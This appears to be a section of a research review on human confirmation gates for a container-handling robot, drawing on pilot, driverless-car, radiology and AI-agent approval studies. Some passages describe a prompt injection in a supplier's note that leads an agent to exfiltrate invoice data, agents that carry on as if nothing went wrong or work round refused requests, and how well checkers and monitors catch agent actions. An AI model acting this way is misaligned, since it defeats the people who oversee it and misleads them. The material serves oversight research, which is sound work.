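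In one of these experiments, people operated a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material, at five levels of automation (Kaber, Onal and Endsley, 2000). Higher levels improved routine performance and reduced workload, but awareness was worse for some problems, and people performed worse when the automation failed.

The meta-analysis scored each experiment with Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if the condition with more automation had the higher result in every pair of conditions, −1 if it had the lower result in every pair, and 0 if there was no trend.

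| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Not scored | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Endsley and Kaber | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Average of all experiments with the measure | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the firmest result, because it comes from 16 experiments that mostly agree. The loss of awareness is much less certain. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers advised caution.

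The meta-analysis also defined awareness broadly and counted following a computer's wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. An operator who knew where every container stood but trusted the software too much would have received a low score. This makes the average less useful for distinguishing lost awareness from rubber-stamping.

At least one entry in the table looks doubtful. The table lists Endsley and Kaber's experiment at +0.80 for workload, meaning that people found the work harder as automation increased, but Endsley and Kaber reported that workload fell when the computer made the choice.

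The score for Endsley and Kiris narrows down what happened at the consent level. Five conditions make ten pairs, and a tau of −0.84 is possible only if more automation went with lower awareness in seven pairs and the other three pairs tied:

−7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.84

Three neighbouring levels must therefore have tied, and consent, the middle of the five levels, must have been one of them. If consent tied with manual control and decision support, operators who approved actions were as aware as those who did the whole job themselves. Otherwise consent tied with the veto level, and asking for approval gave no measurable benefit over letting people object. Endsley and Kiris describe awareness as lower under automated conditions in general, which fits the second possibility better.

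### Where the drop begins

The meta-analysis also examined when automation starts to cause trouble. In the container hall, software could highlight a stain, conclude that container 14 is leaking, decide to grasp it by the rim, and carry out the grasp. The researchers suspected that the important boundary lay between the second and third steps, where software goes from analysing the situation to choosing the action, so they examined the six experiments that compared automation on either side of it.

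In these experiments, tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, while tau for performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The researchers explained this by the generation effect, in which people who choose actions themselves stay better informed. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

If the boundary is real, requiring confirmation puts the operator on the less safe side of it, because the software chooses the container and the grip before the operator sees the request. The researchers recommended that people stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over, but did not say whether approving a choice counts as being involved. A designer who took the finding literally would have the software mark the leaking containers and let the operator decide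 which to lift and how.

Having the operator choose each command would add considerable work. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students who had to make every choice under time pressure understood the task less well. So choosing probably helps awareness when the operator has time to look around before deciding, which is more likely with one slow robot than with four.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

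Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, object that most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it fell as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex workplaces differ in kind from simple ones, so designers of safety-critical systems should not rely on predictions from the laboratory.

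They also doubt that anyone can rank real systems from less to more automated. Several airlines gave their pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels, then abandoned it because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that fit no single order. A single rank would also fail to describe the container robot if it drives by itself but asks before grasping, because the operator is out of the loop for driving and partly in it for grasping.

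Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the prediction on professionals and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided them through the procedures under four conditions, ranging from manual work to a high degree of automation. Awareness increased greatly with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

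Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when a computer assistant breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the failure the crews faced, a valve in the plant did not close, but the computer system helping them kept working. A reliable assistant may well help people deal with a broken valve.

They also criticised the awareness measure, which relied on operators' judgements of how important various readings were at a given moment. An experienced operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had only eight crews in each order of conditions and did not measure routine performance. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, although such ratings can be unreliable.

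The reply shows that the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. It doesn't show that the effect occurs among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question. Skraaning and Jamieson have since turned to defining automation failure, and in 2024 they proposed a classification of its types, based partly on airline accidents.

How well a confirmation gate keeps the operator informed depends heavily on whether the fault is in the equipment or in the robot's software. If a container starts to leak while the software is working properly, the robot's requests may keep the operator well informed, as the procedure system seems to have done for the nuclear crews. But if the software has confused container 14 with container 15, its requests are misleading, and the nuclear experiment gives no reason to expect that an operator who depends on them would notice.

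### Approving compared with choosing

Most of this evidence concerns people who choose or carry out actions, so supporters of confirmation gates can't assume it applies to operators who only confirm commands. The drone experiments are less encouraging, because neither Reynolds nor the MIT researchers found a clear difference in overall awareness between their conditions.

Hancock's study offers the best support for requiring approval, but the pilots' faster responses to warning lights don't show that they understood the situation better. The pilots were also deciding whether to release a weapon, which gives a person more reason to think than most requests from a robot do.

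Designers could make approval more like choosing. The consent level in the coloured-box experiment let students replace the computer's choice with another option, and in KnowNo the user picks between actions when the robot is unsure. A gate could similarly require the operator to answer "Which of these containers is leaking?" before it showed the robot's answer. The operator would have to look at the containers, and a mismatch between the two answers would expose some of the robot's mistakes.

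Having the operator help choose the robot's actions would take longer than having them press a button to confirm each one, and it might tire them. Endsley and Kaber found that performance was worse when a person and a computer both generated options than when either did so alone. It would therefore make sense to let the operator choose from a few options for an important grasp, but not to have them plan every movement with the software.

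Operators could also move the arm by hand for part of each shift. Kaber, in his dissertation *The Effect of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Performance*, tested a similar idea with 30 people who performed a control task while watching a gauge. They used one of five levels of automation, including the consent level, for anywhere from none to all of the time, and worked manually for the rest. The amount of time under automation strongly affected workload and performance on the gauge task, but it affected awareness much less than the level of automation did. Manual practice might keep a container operator's skills fresh, but Kaber's result suggests that it would help less with their awareness while the software chooses each grasp.

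## Whether people notice a wrong command when asked about it

An operator who knows the hall well can still approve a wrong command. In the simplest case, an alert operator receives a single request containing a wrong command. If people often miss the error even then, the confirmation gate has a weakness that rest breaks and motivation won't fix.

### What it takes to catch one error

To catch an error, the operator has to know roughly what the robot should do, see what it is about to do, and have time to compare the two. Suppose container 14 is wet on its left side from a leak, and the software plans to grip it there. An operator who expects a grip on the dry side will object if the request shows where the gripper will touch. An operator who has not thought about the leak will see nothing wrong with the request.

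Olson describes how the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, in 1995 entered a wrong command when they had very little time. They had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and then a clearance to fly directly to a point called Rozo. They entered "R" into the flight management computer, but the computer matched that letter to a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction from the airport. The aircraft almost reversed course while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit the terrain. "R" looks like a reasonable entry for Rozo, so the mistake was visible only in the resulting route.

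Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, distinguishes two ways of detecting such a problem. Pilots can form an expectation and check the instruments against it, or something on the display can catch their attention. They usually have to catch unanticipated errors the second way, which works only if the errors stand out on the display.

### Thirty pilots and eight conflicts

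Airline pilots had told Olson and Sarter that they preferred to be asked for consent. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter tested whether pilots who are asked can give an informed answer. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, called clearances. The automation proposed goals and actions in response to the clearances, and the pilots could reject these proposals.

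Each descent contained a different conflict. Some clearances were wrong, while others were acceptable but the automation carried them out badly. Olson and Sarter (1999) describe these types of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, and each type has a counterpart in the container hall.

| Conflict | In the cockpit | In the container hall |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another restriction on the flight | The robot proposes to move a container that the insurer wants left alone |
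| Impossible goal | The clearance tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The robot proposes to put a container in a space that is already full |
| Automation does too little | It carries out only part of what the pilot expects | The robot moves the container but leaves its spill tray behind |
| Automation does too much | It makes a change that the pilot did not expect | The robot pushes container 13 into the aisle to reach container 14 |
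| Automation does it differently | It performs the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | The robot carries the container past the busy east door |

The researchers also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected.

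The runway change that silently deletes altitude restrictions shows why. A pilot who selects a new runway checks that it appears. It does, so the pilot has no reason to look for missing restrictions. The same check would have exposed the error if the automation had done too little. Likewise, a container operator who wants container 14 in the bay will check that it is going there, and may never look at container 13.

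In Olson's simulator study, which appears to be the same experiment, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect one error still missed it. Olson blames the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The figure covers one error on one page, so it isn't a general miss rate.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. The experiment included only 30 pilots, so this pattern needs confirming.

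Pilots with high trust in air traffic control were also worse at detecting errors, which makes sense if they assumed that the controller's instructions were right. Pilots with low trust in the automation did worse too, which is harder to explain because a suspicious pilot ought to check more carefully.

The experiment probably gave the pilots a better chance of catching errors than ordinary work would. Every descent contained a conflict, so they had good reason to become suspicious after the first few. A container operator can usually take longer to decide, which would help with errors like those the pilots missed because they were hurried. The extra time would help less when the operator never thinks to check a container.

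### Sending the command with one button

Aviation researchers had a related worry about approving clearances by pressing a button. If a digital message loads a clearance directly into the flight computer, the pilot doesn't have to enter it by hand and may think about it less.

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, found some evidence that pilots detect more errors in clearances that load automatically than in clearances they program themselves. Hahn and Hansman sent working airline pilots a mix of acceptable and wrong clearances during simulated descents. The wrong ones led into bad weather, to the wrong destination, to the wrong point for the approach or along an illogical route. They think automatic loading left the pilots free to consider where the clearance would take them.

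In Olson's study, automatic loading made pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice the error in a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to correct it or tried to fix the autopilot, which they wrongly thought was faulty.

These results are compatible because the errors differed. A pilot has to look ahead to recognise a route into a storm, and having less to type helps with that. Recognising an impossible descent requires knowing the present altitude, which manual entry may have helped the pilot remember. An operator who only approves a robot's commands might similarly be good at noticing that a container is going to the wrong bay but forget that the gripper is already holding something. A confirmation request should therefore show the robot's present state as well as its plan.

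Hahn and Hansman also compared voice, text and graphics. Graphics gave the best detection, and they recommended combining them with text because the two help in different ways. Reading the clearance back to the controller seemed useful, but they had too few pilots to be sure.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, and the car was the first vehicle to do so.

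*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. Three other cars passed the bus first. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

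The worker answered a question of fact, but answering "no" also gave the car permission to drive, which the wording did not indicate. At an ordinary confirmation gate, "no" keeps the machine still. The question also combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not established whether any of this contributed to the mistake. Its preliminary report does not describe what the worker could see or give a probable cause.

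The case also shows that asking a person for help can make a machine less safe, since the car had already stopped correctly and the person's answer introduced the error. When the person answers "no" but the car's sensors still suggest active signals, a more cautious design could keep the car stopped until someone has seen a closer picture.

Waymo had recently corrected a different fault. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because their software wrongly classified them as being in its way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, about eight weeks before the case in Austin.

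Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update, so in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether it was an adequate remedy. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars and the causes of those later incidents, so it may show how often a remote worker's answer played a part. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), but a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, so this doesn't show that the problem has gone.

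### Four screens for the same request

Better wording might have helped the worker in Michigan. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested with software agents how much a better request can achieve in general.

One paper examines actions that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Similarly, a robot's request to put a cloth in the ordinary waste bin would look fine unless the operator knew that the robot had used the cloth to wipe up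 acid.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests that people approved | Legitimate requests that people approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
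| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen showed the user's restriction word for word. Just above the buttons, a single statement described what the file contained and who would receive it. The screen also highlighted the earlier events that supported this statement, but it did not indicate whether the action broke the restriction.

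With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they knew their job was to review them. Giving them more facts accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log (95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

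Compared with the short description, the consequence screen led people to approve 37 fewer unsafe requests but only 7 fewer legitimate ones, out of 120 of each. A general tendency to refuse more requests therefore explains little of the drop in unsafe approvals.

The trade-off changes when errors are rare. In the earlier example, a robot proposes 1,000 commands, 20 of them wrong. At the rates in this study, an operator with the short description would catch 9 of the wrong commands and refuse about 82 correct ones. With the consequence screen, the operator would catch 15 and refuse about 139. Catching six more errors might justify 57 more needless refusals if the robot is handling acid, but probably not if it is moving empty boxes. The real rates would probably differ too, since people who see an error in one of every 50 requests are likely to refuse less often than people who see one in every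 two.

The consequence screen had no advantage over the log when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a long chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

They also tested the software that supplies the facts for the screen. It records what the agent does and tracks where each file's contents came from. In separate trials with two small language models, the software blocked any action that it judged to be a violation or could not assess. Blocking reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers conclude that software should settle the cases it can, and that people are most useful where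 it is uncertain. This approach depends on a complete record of events, which is harder to obtain in a hall full of containers than on a computer.

### Commands that conceal their effects

Reports of real damage show what an uninformative confirmation request looks like. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, someone suffered actual harm, while the rest demonstrated an attack or described a flaw.

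Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of approval prompts that did not tell the user enough. One coding agent asked for approval of a dense script of checks and search patterns that only replaced one word in one file. Short commands can be just as obscure. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

In 80 reports, some of which may overlap with the 31, users had switched on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to improve. Clearer prompts would therefore have directly addressed only a minority of the cases. They might also have helped indirectly, because Zhong and colleagues think that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. The reports cannot show how often a poor prompt leads to damage, because people rarely post about prompts that caused no trouble.

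The agents were often a poor source of information about what they had done. In 68 per cent of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This is another reason not to rely on a language model's own description of a robot's command.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user reviews them. The user sees which files have changed and then accepts or discards the changes, instead of guessing what a command will do. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

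A robot can't lift a drum without changing the real hall. Before the lift, its software can only predict the result, for example in a simulation, and the operator has to judge the prediction. Physical actions are closer to the accesses that YoloFS still prompts the user about beforehand, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo.

### What a robot's request should display

Together, these studies suggest that a request should show the robot's path, what it will touch, and what the scene will look like afterwards. It should also remind the operator of the original instruction, which the plan has to satisfy. For the container robot, the request might have six parts.

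| Part | What the operator sees | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Move container 14 to the bay. Keep the aisle clear." | The plan breaks a restriction |
| Present state | A camera picture with its age, and whether the gripper is empty | The plan starts from a wrong or outdated assumption |
| Path | The space that the arm and the container will pass through, drawn over the picture | The container will swing across someone's workplace |
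| Contact | A close-up of the label and the place where the gripper will close | The robot has chosen the wrong container or the wet side |
| End state | Container 14 in the bay, container 13 in the aisle | The robot will change something that nobody asked it to change |
| Unknowns | "Contents of container 14 not confirmed" | The software lacks a fact that the operator may have |

The path shown should include the load, because a drum sticks out further than the gripper holding it. For checking the contact, a close-up of the container's real label is better than the software's name for it, because that name may be wrong. Numbers such as the gripping force would be easier to judge on a bar that also marks the safe limit. Olson recommends graphics for this kind of comparison because people find several separate numbers harder to combine.

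The request should show the end state most prominently, since the pilots were worst at noticing unrequested changes. The software could compare the predicted scene with the present one to find changes the operator didn't ask for. These should go at the top of the request, for example "Container 13 will move one metre into the aisle", so that the operator doesn't have to think of checking container 13.

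The buttons should name what will happen. "Lift container 14" and "Keep the arm still" are less likely to be misunderstood than "yes" and "no", especially if the robot's question was about the container and not about its next action.

The full display takes longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the consequence screen took about twice as long as the short description, and people rated the work much more demanding. The full display therefore makes more sense for a whole grasp or the delivery to the bay than for each small movement.

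A preview also repeats the planning software's mistakes, so if the robot has chosen the wrong container, operators can tell only from the photographed label. Contact is also hard to predict, because liquid shifts inside a drum and a wet rim slips. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead people, and they want a study that deliberately includes such summaries. Robot designers could run a similar test in a simulator by showing operators some previews that omit a displaced container and others that show the wrong label, then counting how many of each the operators reject.

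## How repeated approval becomes automatic

Even diligent operators who read a robot's requests carefully at first can end up approving them without checking, because each step towards that habit seems reasonable at the time.

### Why checking stops

Suppose the container robot's operator starts the shift by comparing every label with the instruction and following every planned path. The first forty commands are correct, so these checks find no errors. Each press of "approve" moves the arm and brings the job closer to completion. The operator then tries checking more quickly, which seems to work just as well because the next forty commands are also correct. By mid-morning, the operator presses the button as soon as the request appears. Skipping the check does no harm until a command is wrong, so the operator has had no warning to slow down.

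Refusing a command stops the job, and the operator then has to correct the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an interviewee who refused several of a software agent's requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust.

Careful reading also takes time. People typically spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen. At that rate, an operator would need more than nine hours to read 1,000 requests. If two of those requests were wrong, the operator would spend over four and a half hours reading for each error.

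Experiments on people who watch automation show a similar decline. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, asked people to fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for automation failures. They monitored much worse when the automation was as reliable as real systems, and their monitoring declined with experience. They also trusted reliable automation more, and those with more trust in it monitored it worse.

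Failing to notice an error can further increase an operator's trust in automation. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, once by overlooking a target and once by reporting one that wasn't there. The overlooked target was identified by 34 per cent of participants and the false report by 67 per cent. Trust rose among people who missed the failures and fell among those who noticed them. A robot operator who unknowingly approves a bad grasp may likewise count it as another success.

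Code review resembles a confirmation gate because the reviewer must accept or refuse each change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. From the lowest to the highest tenth of experience, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their effort on line-specific comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general drift towards leniency doesn't explain the rise. Part of the rise may have come from reviewers learning which AI changes deserved approval. The typical change did not get smaller, but size is a poor guide to whether code is correct.

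### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who keep looking miss more targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made it widely known with a 2005 experiment in which people searched artificial X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images as when they appeared in half.

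Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

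Rarity was not the only difference between the laboratory and work, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and her colleagues argue that lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since motivation should have been higher at work, where the patients seemed real.

Very rare targets may be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game called Airport Scanner spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

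*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations that grew as targets became rarer. There was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

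The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This is a bad sign for confirmation gates, because the operator sees the robot complete one approved command after another. With each success, the operator has more reason to believe that errors are rare, and may then need stronger evidence before objecting to an odd-looking grip.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In an experiment with 60 people, they compared targets that appeared 10 and 50 per cent of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to attention drifting from the task. Shorter stints might help an operator whose mind wanders, but they would do less for an alert operator who no longer expects to find anything.

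### A better robot and a worse approver

If people are less likely to catch errors when errors are rare and when they trust the robot, engineers who make a robot more reliable also make its operator worse at catching the errors that remain. For example, if they cut the container robot's errors from 20 to 2 in every 1,000 commands, the share of errors the operator catches might drop from 70 to 30 per cent.

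| Per 1,000 commands | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands proposed | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong commands the operator stops | 14 | 0.6 |
| Wrong commands that get through | 6 | 1.4 |
| Requests answered for each error stopped | 71 | About 1,700 |

The hall is safer than before, but the gate contributes much less to its safety and still holds up the robot 1,000 times.

A small improvement to the robot could even let more errors through. If errors fell from 20 to 15 and the operator's catch rate fell from 70 to 55 per cent, the number of missed errors would rise from 6 to 6.75. This happens whenever the operator's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the robot's error rate shrinks. But a miss rate of 30 per cent can grow at most 3.3-fold, to 100 per cent, so a robot that made a quarter as many errors would be safer than the old one even if nobody checked its commands.

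### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how carefully people read approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study using Claude Code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

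Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the checker in its "auto mode", a language model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. Having a tester review everything that passed the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

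Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's refusal rate did not change with session length. The decline fits the idea that people learn to stop checking. But repetition within a session can't explain why testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may never have seen the prompts as their responsibility.

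In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half the requests were unsafe, people who saw only a short description refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones. The difference between the two studies is in the direction that the visual-search experiments predict. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity, because Hossain's participants knew they were there to review requests, and the tasks and commands also differed.

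Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, customers approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents.

### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the checker its default, so it benefits if people do badly and the checker does well. The test commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the checker to catch than subtler mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic warned then against using the checker in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

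The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Some may have approved a destructive command because they assumed that damage in a test environment didn't matter. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

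A robot operator may also see the gripper heading for the wrong drum, whereas a tester had to understand the text of a command. But an operator in the next room who answers hundreds of requests on a screen has a job quite like the testers'. That operator could well develop the same habit, although the 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of their catch rate.

The 97 per cent approval rate is much weaker evidence of carelessness. If one request in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, so a user who approved 97 per cent would be refusing too many. Only the share of harmful requests that people refuse can show whether they are checking.

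The rejected plans are also inconclusive. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and doing so wastes little effort because work has not begun. But the figure does show that these users don't approve everything on the screen. They may think harder about a plan because its purpose is easier to judge than a single command's.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions came from real work, but a language model graded the harm. Users who chose auto mode may also have had different tasks, so the checker may not account for the whole difference.

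### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If every request uses up some of the operator's attention, asking about every action could let more harm through than asking about fewer. Turan (2026) simulates this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and software gave each a risk score. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the software didn't refer it or the reviewer missed it.

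The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, follows this formula:

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until *l* exceeds *C*. Reliability then falls by the slope with each further review until it reaches the minimum, *r*_min. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and the minimum to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80 per cent after 35 reviews, 50 per cent after 50, and 20 per cent from 65 onwards. Ten harmless requests during the decline therefore take 20 percentage points off the chance of catching a dangerous action that comes next.

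| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, referring every action means 125 reviews, and the reviewer's reliability is at its 20 per cent minimum for almost half of them. Average reliability is about 49 per cent. If the software refers only 64 per cent of the actions, the reviewer sees 80, and average reliability rises to about 65 per cent. Some dangerous actions then go ahead without review, but the reviewer is more attentive and catches enough additional ones to more than offset them.

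Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he acknowledges that his result follows directly from it. The simulation shows that asking for approval less often can be safer if people tire this way, but it can't show that they do. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is generous given that Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early in their sessions. The simulated reviewer never recovers with rest, and the formula doesn't account for how rare errors are.

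The mix of actions is also unusual, because Turan chose hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including 52 that only needed someone's approval. In a hall where 2 per cent of commands are wrong, an operator who reviewed every command would give nearly all their attention to correct ones. The best share to refer to the operator might then be far below 64 per cent, if the software could pick out most of the wrong commands. Turan's software was poor at this, and had to refer nearly every safe action in order to refer every dangerous one.

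### Planting harmless errors

The most direct way to measure an operator's catch rate is to include wrong commands on purpose. The container robot's software might occasionally pair a request to move container 14 with a photograph of container 15. If the operator approves it, the software records a miss and discards the command, so the arm never moves.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for banks' software agents in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They would also reclassify a human-approved system if its records showed that people accepted requests by reflex. It would then count as a system that works by itself and asks for help only when unsure, whatever its settings required.

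Airport security in many countries already uses planted targets. Software called Threat Image Projection adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly scores are too low must take more training.

Planted errors may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the real trials. Students found it more often when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with known targets, and the students rarely reported targets that weren't there.

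In a second experiment, however, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. If every planted error in the container hall were a wrong label, the operator might learn to check labels and still overlook a path across someone's workplace. The planted requests should therefore include each kind of error the robot might make.

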